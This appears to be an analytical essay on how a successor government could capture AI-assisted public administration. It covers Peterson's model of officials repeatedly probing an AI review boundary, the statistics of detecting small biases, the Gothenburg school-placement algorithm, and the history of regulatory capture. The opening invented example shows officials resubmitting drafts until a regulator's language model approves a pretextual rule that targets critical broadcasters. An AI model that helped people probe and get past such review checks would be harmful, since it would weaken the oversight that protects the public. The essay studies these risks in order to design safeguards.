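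In an invented example, a government wants to silence broadcasters who criticise it. It inherits a media regulator that uses a language model to check every draft decision against the law. The model flags a draft that names the broadcasters, and also a ban on foreign loans, because nobody has consulted the public. After a dozen more attempts, the model approves a rule that makes stations refinance certain debts within 60 days, which only the critical stations would struggle to do.

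A government could wear down human reviewers in the same way, but reviewers would disagree about what the law allows. Software with fixed criteria gives much the same answer every time, so officials learn from each attempt and can reuse wording that has already passed.

Peterson divides a government's possible actions into clearly lawful, clearly unlawful and contested ones. The agency's review process sorts the same actions into two groups, "pass" and "flag". The line between these groups is the review boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface". "Alignment" here does not refer to whether an AI system shares human values. Misuse within the rules consists of contested actions that pass review and gradually weaken the limits on the government's power.

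### What the successor inherits

In the model, safeguards come first, because laws, independent offices and trained staff take years to build. Then a government under pressure to save money or work faster decides how much of its administration to automate. Finally, a successor takes office and inherits the automation and the safeguards. The successor is autocratic with probability δ (delta) and otherwise democratic.

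Three quantities describe the inheritance:

- Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
- Codification, *s*, is how far the agency has turned uncertain judgements into fixed, repeatable tests, also from 0 to 1.
- Safeguards, *r*, include limits on how many versions of a plan officials can submit, a separation between the people who test plans and those who carry them out, and quick ways to challenge and reverse a decision.

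Scale and codification tend to rise together. A language model's judgements are uncertain, and an agency can send doubtful cases to a person only if it has enough reviewers. If reviewers can handle 10% of all decisions, they can check half of the automated ones when *x* is 0.2, but only one in eight when *x* is 0.8. To automate more decisions, the agency has to hire more reviewers or treat fewer scores as doubtful, which makes the review boundary sharper.

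### The chance that something gets through

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an action that passes review and could do serious damage, and half of such actions survive long enough to do it. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. A government that makes 20 attempts at each of ten decision points makes 200 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

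The expected number of successes in this example is 200 × 0.005, or 1. When attempts are many and each is unlikely to succeed, the chance of no success at all is very close to exp(−μ). Here μ (mu) is the expected number of successes, and exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Peterson uses this to write the chance *p* that an autocratic successor achieves lasting erosion through actions that pass review:

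*p* = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + η*xs*))

The term μ0 covers abuse of contested law that does not depend on the automated process, and η (eta) determines how much abuse the process adds. Stronger safeguards lower both μ0 and η.

With illustrative values of μ0 = 0.05 and η = 2, if 30% of decisions go through AI-assisted review (*x* = 0.3) and the criteria are fairly loose (*s* = 0.4), then μ = 0.05 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.29 and *p* is about 0.25. If *x* and *s* are both 0.8, μ is 1.33 and *p* is about 0.74.

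With *s* fixed at 0.8, *p* reaches one half when μ reaches 0.693, because exp(−0.693) is one half. Solving 0.05 + 1.6*x* = 0.693 gives a critical scale of about 0.40. If better safeguards halved η to 1, the government could put about 80% of its decisions through the system before *p* reached one half.

Peterson calls this critical scale a threshold and says the danger rises sharply as automation spreads and criteria become more stable. But nothing special happens at 0.40, since one half is just a chosen level of concern. With codification fixed, each step in scale adds less risk than the one before. Going from no automation to *x* = 0.2 raises *p* by 26 percentage points, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it by 14. The risk can accelerate when scale and codification grow together, because doubling both quadruples *xs*.

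All these figures assume that an autocrat has already taken office. If the chance of that is 10%, a *p* of 0.74 means an overall risk of 7.4%.

### Why codification first helps and later harms

An autocrat can also break the law openly, and F0 is the chance that this succeeds. Codification lowers F0 because clear rules and good records make violations easier to prove and reverse. Total failure, *F*, is the chance that an autocrat succeeds by either route, so that courts and other institutions can no longer reliably stop or undo what the government does, even if elections continue. Democracy survives only if both routes fail, which gives:

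*F* = 1 − (1 − F0) × exp(−μ)

The table gives a worked example with F0 = 0.6(1 − *s*)², μ0 = 0 and η*x* = 0.5. These values are again only illustrative.

| Codification, *s* | Open abuse succeeds, F0 | Misuse within the rules succeeds, *p* | Total failure, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
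| 1 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The first written rules and records prevent a great deal of open abuse, so at *s* = 0.3 the benefit of slightly more codification is more than twice the harm. By *s* = 0.8, little open abuse is left to prevent, but further codification still makes the boundary easier to learn, so the harm is about twice the benefit.

Larger or less protected systems reach the turning point earlier. It falls at 0.62 when η*x* is 0.5, at about 0.37 when η*x* is 1, and at about 0.92 when η*x* is 0.1. The formula also implies that reforms aimed only at open lawbreaking help less as misuse within the rules gets easier. Cutting F0 by ten points lowers *F* by about 7.5 points when *p* is 0.25, but by only 2.6 points when *p* is 0.74.

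### Auditability and standardisation

Codification combines auditability, which is how easily outsiders can see and challenge what an agency did, with standardisation, which is how stable and reusable the criteria are for people inside. An agency can change the two separately. For example, it can increase auditability by giving an independent inspector fuller logs, or increase standardisation by sending fewer doubtful cases to a person. In Peterson's equations, auditability only lowers the risk of open abuse, and standardisation only raises the risk of misuse within the rules. The turning point appears because reforms usually increase both at once.

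If the agency in the table had full auditability but a standardisation of only 0.3, total failure would be about 0.14, less than half the lowest figure in the table. But that combination would be expensive. A large system that treats many scores as doubtful needs many human reviewers, and agencies often automate because they can't afford them.

Evidence from Chile also suggests that more auditing does not always help. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) compared public bodies just above and just below the cut-offs that made an audit more likely. After an audit, officials held fewer open auctions and gave more contracts directly to suppliers they had chosen, often by declaring an emergency. The auditors' checklist had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and four to seven for direct contracts, so officials had more chances to be caught in a mistake when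 they held an auction. Gerardino and colleagues also cite studies in which audits reduced corruption. The effect of auditing seems to depend on what auditors check and whether officials can switch to a procedure with fewer checks.

### Why automation adopted under pressure is hard to undo

Peterson assumes that the government adopting automation acts in good faith. It weighs the everyday benefits against the running costs and the risk that an autocrat will inherit the system. When a recession or backlog makes extra capacity more valuable, the government automates more decisions. It also codifies more because reviewers are scarce. If safeguards don't grow at the same rate, the risk rises even though nobody has weakened them.

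After the crisis, a democratic government would want to keep the records but make the criteria less reusable. Peterson proves that the government may rationally stop partway, because agencies have built their routines around the shared criteria and larger systems cost more to take apart. In the example with *x* = 0.8, standardisation would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.4 to bring *p* back to one half. If the government stopped at 0.6, *p* would still be about 0.64.

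Under the formula, the political value of this repair rises as the repair proceeds, although Peterson writes that it falls. Cutting standardisation from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers *p* by about 5 points, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers *p* by about 7. A government that found the first step worthwhile would have a stronger political reason to take the next one. It would stop early only if repair costs rose fast enough or each step sacrificed more of the everyday benefits than the one before. The proof assumes costs high enough to stop the repair early, and Peterson gives no evidence of how common such costs are.

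### How much depends on the assumptions

Peterson does not estimate any of the model's parameters from data, so the equations cannot give the actual risk in any country. Codification has no natural unit, so nobody could say whether a given agency scores 0.4 or 0.6. Scale is clearly defined, but the American government's inventory counts uses of AI and does not show what share of decisions they affect.

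The shape of the curves matters as much as the values. The table keeps η*x* at 0.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safest level of *s* | *F* at that level | *F* at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example above | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Every step of codification deters open abuse equally | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Codification also shrinks the contested area, by up to 80% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
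| The autocrat tries only the more promising route | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

More codification never becomes harmful if deterrence rises in equal steps or the contested area shrinks quickly. Peterson acknowledges in an appendix that clearer law could remove the reversal, but argues that procedures can become stable while deeper constitutional disputes remain open. That seems plausible for a question such as how far emergency powers reach, but less so for a benefit formula.

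The number of successes an autocrat needs matters even more. With *x* and *s* at 0.8, *p* is 0.74 if one lasting action is enough, but only 0.15 if it takes three. Peterson also includes the version that requires more than one lasting action, and more automation still raises the risk. The lower figure fits better if democracies usually survive a single bad rule.

The formula also treats decision points as independent, although different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

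*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. These studies concern ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence that a trick used successfully on one agency's model would work on another's.

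Peterson argues that shared weaknesses could make large-scale automation more dangerous than the formula implies, but the arithmetic supports this only under some conditions. In the example with 200 attempts, each of the ten decision points had about a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the points were fully linked, so that either all ten were compromised or none were, the chance of any success would drop from 63% to 9.5%. If serious erosion required successes at three or more points, its chance would be about 6% with independent points and 9.5% with fully linked ones. Shared weaknesses therefore increase the danger when an autocrat needs several successes, or when a success in one agency makes the next one easier.

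Codification might also make misuse easier to reverse, an effect the model leaves out. In Arkansas, one court ruling barred the state from using its home-care algorithm for anyone. If a hundred officials had each bent a vague rule differently, the people affected might have needed a hundred separate cases.

### What evidence could refute it

Officials learn to exploit fixed boundaries even without AI. In Colombia, a survey gave each family a poverty score, and urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found that after local officials learned the formula, around 1997, the number of families at each score dropped abruptly just above 47. Household surveys with no benefits at stake showed no such drop. The drop was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections and appeared smaller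 where more people read newspapers. But much of this was probably cheating, such as changing families' answers, so it is better evidence that insiders learn a boundary than that they stay within the rules.

Hungary offers a closer parallel to lawful manoeuvring. In 2011, the year after a new government won a landslide, parliament let public bodies choose whom to invite to bid for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints, about $90,000. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that expected values bunched just under the limit. Public bodies chose the new procedure more often when a bidder had connections to the governing party, and the procedure raised prices by an estimated 6 to 8%. However, the new government had created this limit, whereas the successor in Peterson's model inherits one.

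Bunching does not prove abuse. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian public bodies set contract values below the thresholds above which they had less discretion. But this was associated with shorter projects and smaller cost overruns, and results got worse after a reform reduced it. The officials seem mostly to have been avoiding rules that were too strict.

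Designers can make a boundary harder to exploit. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, who could earn money if an app judged from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Revealing how the app decided made standard methods 23% less accurate on average, but a method that allowed for how easily people could change each habit lost only about 8%. The experiment may understate how much government insiders could learn, because they would have more time and better access than these participants.

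In 2025, a new American administration inherited the National Endowment for the Humanities' process for reviewing grants, but DOGE bypassed it when cutting them. Truthout's *Fed Judge Rules DOGE Illegally and “Blatantly” Used DEI Terms* reports that a federal judge found DOGE's process "did not conform to, or even resemble" the endowment's ordinary review. In the model, this counts as open abuse. It is only one case, and a government that had patiently worked within the review process would have attracted less attention.

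Peterson makes three predictions that future data could contradict. The first is that, after a change of government, actions that pass review but provoke public objections will be more common in agencies with broader automation and more stable criteria. The second is that this effect will be strongest where officials get quick feedback and the same people test and carry out plans, and weaker where AI only advises. The third is that agencies that automated in a crisis will later undo only part of that automation.

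Researchers could test the predictions by following similar agencies, perhaps in different states or cities, through several changes of government. Logs of rejected and resubmitted drafts would be stronger evidence than counts of contested approvals, because researchers could use them to see whether officials were probing the boundary. Counts alone would not be enough, since ambitious but lawful policies also provoke objections, outsiders may object more where records are better, and it is often hard to tell who benefits from a decision. The model's central claim would be wrong if heavily automated agencies showed no more probing or contested approvals than other agencies after a change of government, or if restricting officials' access to feedback made no difference.

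## Why capture could go unnoticed and its beneficiaries stay unclear

Researchers can test Peterson's predictions about misuse within the rules only if they notice that an agency's decisions have changed. Even then, they may not know whether anybody intended the change or who gained from it. Statistics can show that outcomes shifted, but evidence of intent comes mostly from logs, messages and how people react when the shift is discovered. Finding out who gained means tracing money and favours, sometimes for years.

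### How many cases reveal a small tilt

Suppose the hypothetical ministry that pays grants to small firms approves 51% of applications from northern firms and 49% from southern ones, although the two groups are equally deserving. A journalist collects the results of 500 applications from each region. Approval rates in samples of this size often differ by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For two groups of *n* cases with approval rates near 50%, it is about √(0.5/*n*). With 500 cases per group, that is about three percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap the journalist is looking for.

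By convention, researchers call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) equal to 0.02 gives about 9,800 cases per group. With 500 cases per group, the journalist has roughly a one in ten chance of a significant result.

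If the ministry handled 1,000 applications a year from each region, an outsider who saw every result would need almost ten years to collect enough results to detect the bias. By then southern firms would have received about 200 fewer grants than northern ones. No single firm could have identified the bias from its own refusal. Of every 510 southern firms refused, only ten would have succeeded at a fair rate of 50%, and no firm could have known whether it was one of those ten.

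Detecting a one-percentage-point gap would require about 39,000 cases per group. Outsiders also may not know which groups to compare. If they test 20 unrelated characteristics at the 5% level, they should expect one false alarm even if the system is fair. A standard correction for this raises the number of cases needed to detect a two-point gap to about 18,700 per group. Real groups are also seldom equally deserving, so outsiders need the facts behind each decision as well as the result.

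People with access to the full data need far fewer cases to detect the tilt. Suppose it affects only firms with borderline scores, which make up a fifth of applicants. The gap among those firms is then ten points, and an analyst who can see the scores needs about 390 borderline cases from each region, which fewer than 2,000 applications per region would provide.

An auditor who can run the system can find a two-point tilt that the journalist cannot find with the same number of southern files. The auditor takes 500 southern applications, changes only the address, and runs them again as northern ones. A two-point tilt would turn about ten refusals into approvals. If the system is otherwise consistent and no decision changes the other way, ten changes in one direction are very unlikely to be chance. The method depends on guessing what to change, so it could miss a tilt triggered by something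 other than the address.

### Gothenburg's school placements

In spring 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to public schools. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation and whose son was one of the pupils, describes the case in an article for the think tank FEPS (2025). The algorithm measured distances in a straight line, although the city's rules counted the walking or cycling route. A wide river divides Gothenburg, so the algorithm assigned several hundred children to schools on the opposite bank. Children who lived near those schools lost their places as a result and had to go elsewhere.

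Kronblad says the system optimised only for distance and ignored parents' wishes. But 78% of families got their first choice, perhaps because many wanted the nearest school.

The shift in outcomes was obvious within weeks. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), a statement issued in May, gives preliminary figures for a school choice round covering about 12,000 pupils. The share who got none of the schools they had listed rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2020, and about 875 families appealed. The city warned that the two years were hard to compare because parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019, but a longer list should have made it easier to get a listed school. A nine-point rise among so many children is far too large to be chance, and anyone could see it without access to the code.

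The cause was much harder to establish. Kronblad emailed the city about 20 times asking for the algorithm and never received it. She sued, asking the administrative court to rule on whether the whole system was legal rather than on her son's placement. Her evidence was a list of actual placements, from which she had worked out how the algorithm must have operated. She lost because the court placed the burden of proof on her and wanted firmer evidence that the code was unlawful, which she could hardly supply without the code. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) reports that the city resisted disclosure by arguing that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed the code.

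The city's auditors, who did have access, confirmed the fault about a year after the placements. In March 2021 they gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). But they did not recommend holding its members liable. According to Kronblad, about 700 children spent all their junior high school years at the wrong school.

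The city had corrected some placements earlier, in May 2020, when it offered new places to about 70 pupils entering year 4, including some whose parents had not appealed. It also promised that no child would lose a place the family wanted to keep, which limited how many mistakes it could reverse.

Even with the code, an investigator might not have been able to explain a particular child's placement. Göteborgs Stad later told a national inquiry that it had re-run the admissions that spring as circumstances changed, five times on a large scale and more times than it could count on a smaller scale. To reconstruct a placement, an investigator would need the data and settings from the run that produced it.

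In a school-placement case, the same court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), wrote that the person challenging a municipal decision normally has to prove it unlawful, but that the burden can sometimes move to the municipality, which must then be able to show the basis for its decision. The court cited a precedent from 2010, so the principle already existed when Kronblad sued. If judges treated an algorithm as part of the basis for a decision, parents in her position would have a much better chance of winning.

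### Four explanations for the same gap

Kronblad thinks the city probably made an honest mistake, and a straight-line measure has no obvious political beneficiary. But an outside review found that Gothenburg politicians, managers and parents had put improper pressure on individual case officers over placements that year, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020). None of the pupils in the reviewers' sample had received a wrong placement because of it. The reviewers also warned that the city had no proper system for managing cases, which created a risk that staff had changed decisions without good grounds. Officials therefore had the opportunity to give in to pressure, but the straight-line measure, which did the most damage, seems to have had a different origin.

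A gap in outcomes seldom identifies its own cause. Suppose the ministry approves 52% of firms that use one company's accounting software and 50% of other firms. At least four things could explain this:

- The model reads files from that software more reliably, and nobody has noticed.
- The contractor that runs the system earns a fee for each application it closes without human review. It has therefore tuned the system for the commonest file format, without caring which firms gain.
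- The ministry has published a rule that rewards good digital bookkeeping, which this software makes easier.
- A manager at the contractor owns shares in the software company and has secretly added an instruction to favour its customers.

The approval figures could be identical in all four cases. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues more generally that one can learn little about an algorithm's real effects from its statistical properties without also examining the organisation and the politics around it. To tell the four explanations apart, investigators would need the following kinds of evidence.

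| Evidence | Error | Vendor incentive | Lawful policy | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the gap | Oversight or routine update | A choice that raised the vendor's income | A published rule or order | A change that bypassed approval |
| Who knew | Nobody at first | The vendor's staff | Anyone who read the rule | A few people who kept quiet |
| Tests before launch | None for this problem | Tests of speed and cost | Tests against the rule | Tests of who would gain |
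| Reaction to discovery | Correction | A dispute over the contract | An open defence | Concealment, or the same result by another route |
| Links to those who gained | None that matter | Fees that don't depend on who wins | Reasons given in the policy | Money, jobs, votes or favours |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. Australian officials kept Robodebt going despite legal warnings, but mainly to save public money. Someone who has captured a system may correct it as soon as they are caught and call the bias a mistake. Officials may also keep a system secret for an innocent reason, such as stopping applicants from gaming a fraud check.

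One suspicious fact is rarely enough to establish capture. Suppose capture causes one in 100 unexplained gaps, and investigators find a change that bypassed approval in 60% of the captured systems and 2% of the others. Among 10,000 gaps, 60 captured systems and 198 others would have such a change, so capture would explain only 23% of those cases.

Suppose investigators also look for payments from the favoured firms to the person who made the change, and find them in half of the captured cases and 2% of the innocent ones. That leaves 30 captured systems and about four innocent ones, so the probability of capture rises to 88%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated, but it shows why investigators need access to contracts, messages and bank records as well as the software.

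Logs may also fail to show who made a change. xAI could tell when the edit to Grok's prompt was made but never said publicly who made it. If a team shares one account, even the agency may be unable to tell who was responsible for an edit. Intent can also be divided among several people, as when one writes a biased instruction, another approves it without understanding it, and a third notices the effect and says nothing.

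A return to normal doesn't establish the cause either. In 2021, 85% of the Gothenburg families who listed schools got their first choice, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021). A repaired algorithm could explain this, but the city had also been working to create more school places.

### Who gained, and whether they knew

Any change in how an agency divides a fixed budget helps somebody, so finding a winner does not show that the winner caused the change. If investigators compared 50 industries before and after an update to the system, perhaps 25 would have gained. Some of those would have lobbyists, or owners who knew a minister, even if nobody had influenced the update.

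Gains are hard to trace when many people share them. In the example where a change of weights moved $40 million a year to Region B, the gain would be $20 a year per person if the region had two million people. Hardly anyone would notice, though the region's governor might win some votes by opening a new road built with the money.

Other gains arrive late. An official who biases a system towards a company might get nothing until the company offers them a job three years later, when few people would connect the two events. Gains can also be incidental. A system that wrongly refuses a grant to one bakery helps the bakery across the street, whose owner may not know the grant exists.

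The person who controls a system may not be among those who visibly benefit from it. In Australia's sports grants affair, for example, clubs got the money while the governing coalition hoped for votes.

A contractor could make manipulation harder to trace. Suppose it secretly set the system to favour firms in a minister's constituency, hoping that the grateful minister would renew its contract. The firms would receive grants and the minister would become more popular, possibly without either knowing why. The contractor's reward would look like an ordinary renewal. An investigator who looked only at who had received the grants or gained politically would suspect the firms or the minister, not the contractor.

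Sometimes nobody is in control. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) distinguishes the misuse of AI from systemic harms, which result from many people's actions without any one person causing them. For example, 30 agencies might each buy the same model because it is cheap, and all 30 might then undervalue businesses that keep their accounts on paper. Larger firms would gain across the government without anyone having planned it.

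Innocent beneficiaries also make biased decisions harder to undo. Some Gothenburg families probably got a place at a popular school because the algorithm misjudged how far away other children lived. They had filled in the form honestly, and taking the place away would have harmed another child. Governments face the same problem when they try to recover grants that firms have already spent on wages. Someone who had captured a grants system could count on such firms to oppose a reversal, even without contacting them.

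Evidence that a system favours a particular party or company is stronger if the bias shifts when that beneficiary's interests change. A programme that favours a party's marginal seats might simply favour suburbs with many young families, but that explanation becomes much less plausible if an election makes different seats marginal and the money soon moves to them. Similarly, if a favoured company sells a subsidiary and the subsidiary's applications start to fail, ownership probably influenced the decisions. These tests take time and require the agency to keep comparable data from before and after the change.

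### Losers whom nobody recognised for years

In 2018 the United Kingdom began ranking many of the patients waiting for a donated liver by a Transplant Benefit Score, which was meant to send each liver to the person who would gain most from it. The score is an estimate of how long a patient will survive over the next five years with a transplant, minus the estimate without one. It put younger patients at a disadvantage, but this didn't get wide attention until 2023, when published research and a *Financial Times* investigation exposed it.

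The five-year limit explains much of the problem. Suppose a 30-year-old would on average survive 4.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 0.8 years. A 65-year-old would survive 2.0 years without one and 4.0 with one, a gain of 2.0. The older patient ranks first, even if the younger one would live another 30 years with the new liver, because the score ignores everything after the fifth year. Helping the person in most immediate danger is a reasonable aim, but the five-year limit largely determined the ethical choice between that aim and saving the most years over a lifetime.

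The limit was not secret, unlike the code that Gothenburg withheld, but it took years to recognise whom the limit would hurt. A patient who is still waiting does not know who received the last liver or what would have happened under another formula. Some young patients get sicker and die on any waiting list, so no single death reveals the limit's effect. Nothing suggests that anyone had captured the scheme, and the older patients who received livers were seriously ill and had no part in designing it.

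Niu mentions a similar American case, in which hospitals and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the score rated the Black patients as healthier. The disparity stayed largely hidden until Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who were outside researchers, published an audit in 2019. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could calculate this because they had patients' health records as well as their scores. Someone with only the scores would have seen sick patients near the top of the list, but could not have known that equally sick patients were further down.

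### Fewer recorded failures in capable states

If people can suffer losses for years without anyone recognising the cause, a country with few known AI failures may have safe systems or may have failures that nobody has noticed. Niu, whose historical argument is about officials who controlled what Chinese emperors read, tried to examine this question with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024.

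The study draws its cases of failure from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. It measures digital administration with the Online Service Index, the part of the United Nations' e-government ranking that rates online government services. Niu compared each country with itself over time, adjusted for a general trend across the years, and used the previous year's index to predict whether any incident would appear in the database. The analysis used 80 observations, each covering one country in one year.

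| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any incident recorded, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents per million people | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

The index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country has any recorded incident that year. In the logit model, the same rise goes with roughly half the odds. The rate of incidents shows no clear link with the index. Niu interprets this as a threshold effect, in which capable administrations absorb problems internally, so fewer reach the public.

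The evidence is thin. The linear estimate is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the logit estimate only just is. The logit model uses only six countries because it has to drop those that had an incident every year or never had one. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would. The database also covers AI failures at private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, and better online services for citizens have no obvious connection with whether a newspaper reports those.

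Even a precise estimate would leave open the possibility that capable states have fewer reported incidents because they fail less. A government with skilled staff and good digital services might catch errors before they hurt anyone. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, but responds that Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal both happened in highly digitised states, where harm built up for a long time with little public attention. These cases show that serious harm can occur while few incidents are reported. But researchers know about them because they became public, so the two cases can't show how often a lack of reports is misleading.

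Auditing a random sample of decisions could show whether digitisation makes government safer or only hides its failures. If it makes government safer, auditors should find fewer errors as services improve. If it only hides failures, the number of public incidents should fall while the error rate in the audits stays the same.

### Would a large transfer of power have visible losers?

Sceptics can reply that a bias large enough to matter much would be detected, because people who lose a lot of money or power usually get angry, and some will have lawyers. Much of the evidence fits this view. Parents in Gothenburg filed hundreds of appeals within weeks, disabled people in Arkansas sued after losing hours of care, and the American grant freeze of 2025 was challenged in court. Those who lose political power are even better placed to object, since they tend to be parties, companies or officials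 with money and access to journalists. If a government used a media regulator's software to ruin critical broadcasters, those broadcasters could publicise it.

The objection is convincing for losses that are large, sudden and easy to compare with what people had before, but it is weaker when the people harmed can see the damage and can't stop it. Robodebt lasted about three years at full scale, even though hundreds of thousands of people received its debt demands.

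Complaints also have to reach someone who can act on them. Bales argues that if AI increases inequality, wealthy people may be shielded from many of its harms, which would make them less aware of those harms and less motivated to fix them. A person who can pay for private treatment has less reason to ask how a public hospital orders its waiting list. Bales presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a forecast, but it suggests that a bias against poor claimants could last longer than an equally large bias against airlines.

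Power can shift without anyone losing something they already had. If planning software drops a diplomatic option before a general sees it, or a drafting tool leaves an exemption out of a bill, nobody is notified that anything was refused.

Small biases can also add up. If someone redirected 2% of the money in 50 programmes that each spend $1 billion a year, each programme would lose only $20 million a year, but the total would be $1 billion. If each programme decided only 500 cases a year from the disfavoured group and 500 from everyone else, a two-percentage-point gap in approval rates would be hard to detect in any one of them.

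But the 50 programmes together would have 25,000 cases per group, more than twice the number needed. The standard error would fall below half a point, and the gap would be clear within a year. Extending a tilt to more programmes therefore makes it easier to expose, if someone outside the scheme has the right to combine the data.

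## How earlier bureaucracies were captured

Governments have used general AI models for only a few years, so nobody yet knows how long someone could keep one under private control, or what would end that control. But people have been taking over human bureaucracies for more than two thousand years, by influencing regulators, filling posts and handling a ruler's papers. Since the 1960s, officials have also fought over government computers. One can compare these precedents by asking what someone controlled and how, who noticed, who gained, and what ended the control.

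### Regulators and the industries they regulate

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Later writers attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to his argument, but he did not use it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

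A government can do things no company can, such as forbidding a rival to open for business. Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from it: cash, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. He expected most industries to prefer limits on competitors, because new firms would soon arrive to share a cash subsidy. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little for most people to campaign about.

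Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he predicted stricter limits in states where rail hauls were short. The data fitted this prediction. After he allowed for the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads, each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Stigler described all three factors as significant, but road quality had no clear link with the limits for six-wheel trucks.

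A correlation like this does not show that railroads wrote the limits, but the rules in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence. Those states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves does not affect how much it damages the road, so it is hard to think of a reason for this rule other than protecting the railroads.

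Stigler later advised that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote this advice in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* and reject it, citing the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An investigator who looks for the winners from a software update will also find some, whether or not the update was meant to benefit them.

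Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only if it passes three tests. The person making it must offer an account of the public interest that others could disprove. There must be evidence that policy moved from that interest towards the industry's. There must also be evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many well-known claims of capture fail the last test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one lawyer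 with a stake in the matter expected the commission to become useful to the railroads.

An industry can also gain from regulation it did not seek. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to make banks safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how compliance costs drove out many smaller banks. Large banks gained from having fewer rivals, but that alone does not show they lobbied for expensive rules.

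Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. They add corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules or enforcement relaxed instead of using them against competitors. An industry that arranged for a tax office's audit software to skip its companies would be an example. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulators are probably subject to weak capture and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. A ProMarket reassessment of Stigler's article, published fifty years after the article appeared, likewise lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness.

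The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, comes closest to passing all three tests. Stigler observed that it had not admitted a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But Carpenter and Moss say that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the policy "remains elusive". It is also unclear how much the airlines gained, because they could not compete on price and instead competed with more frequent flights and better meals, which used up much of the extra revenue.

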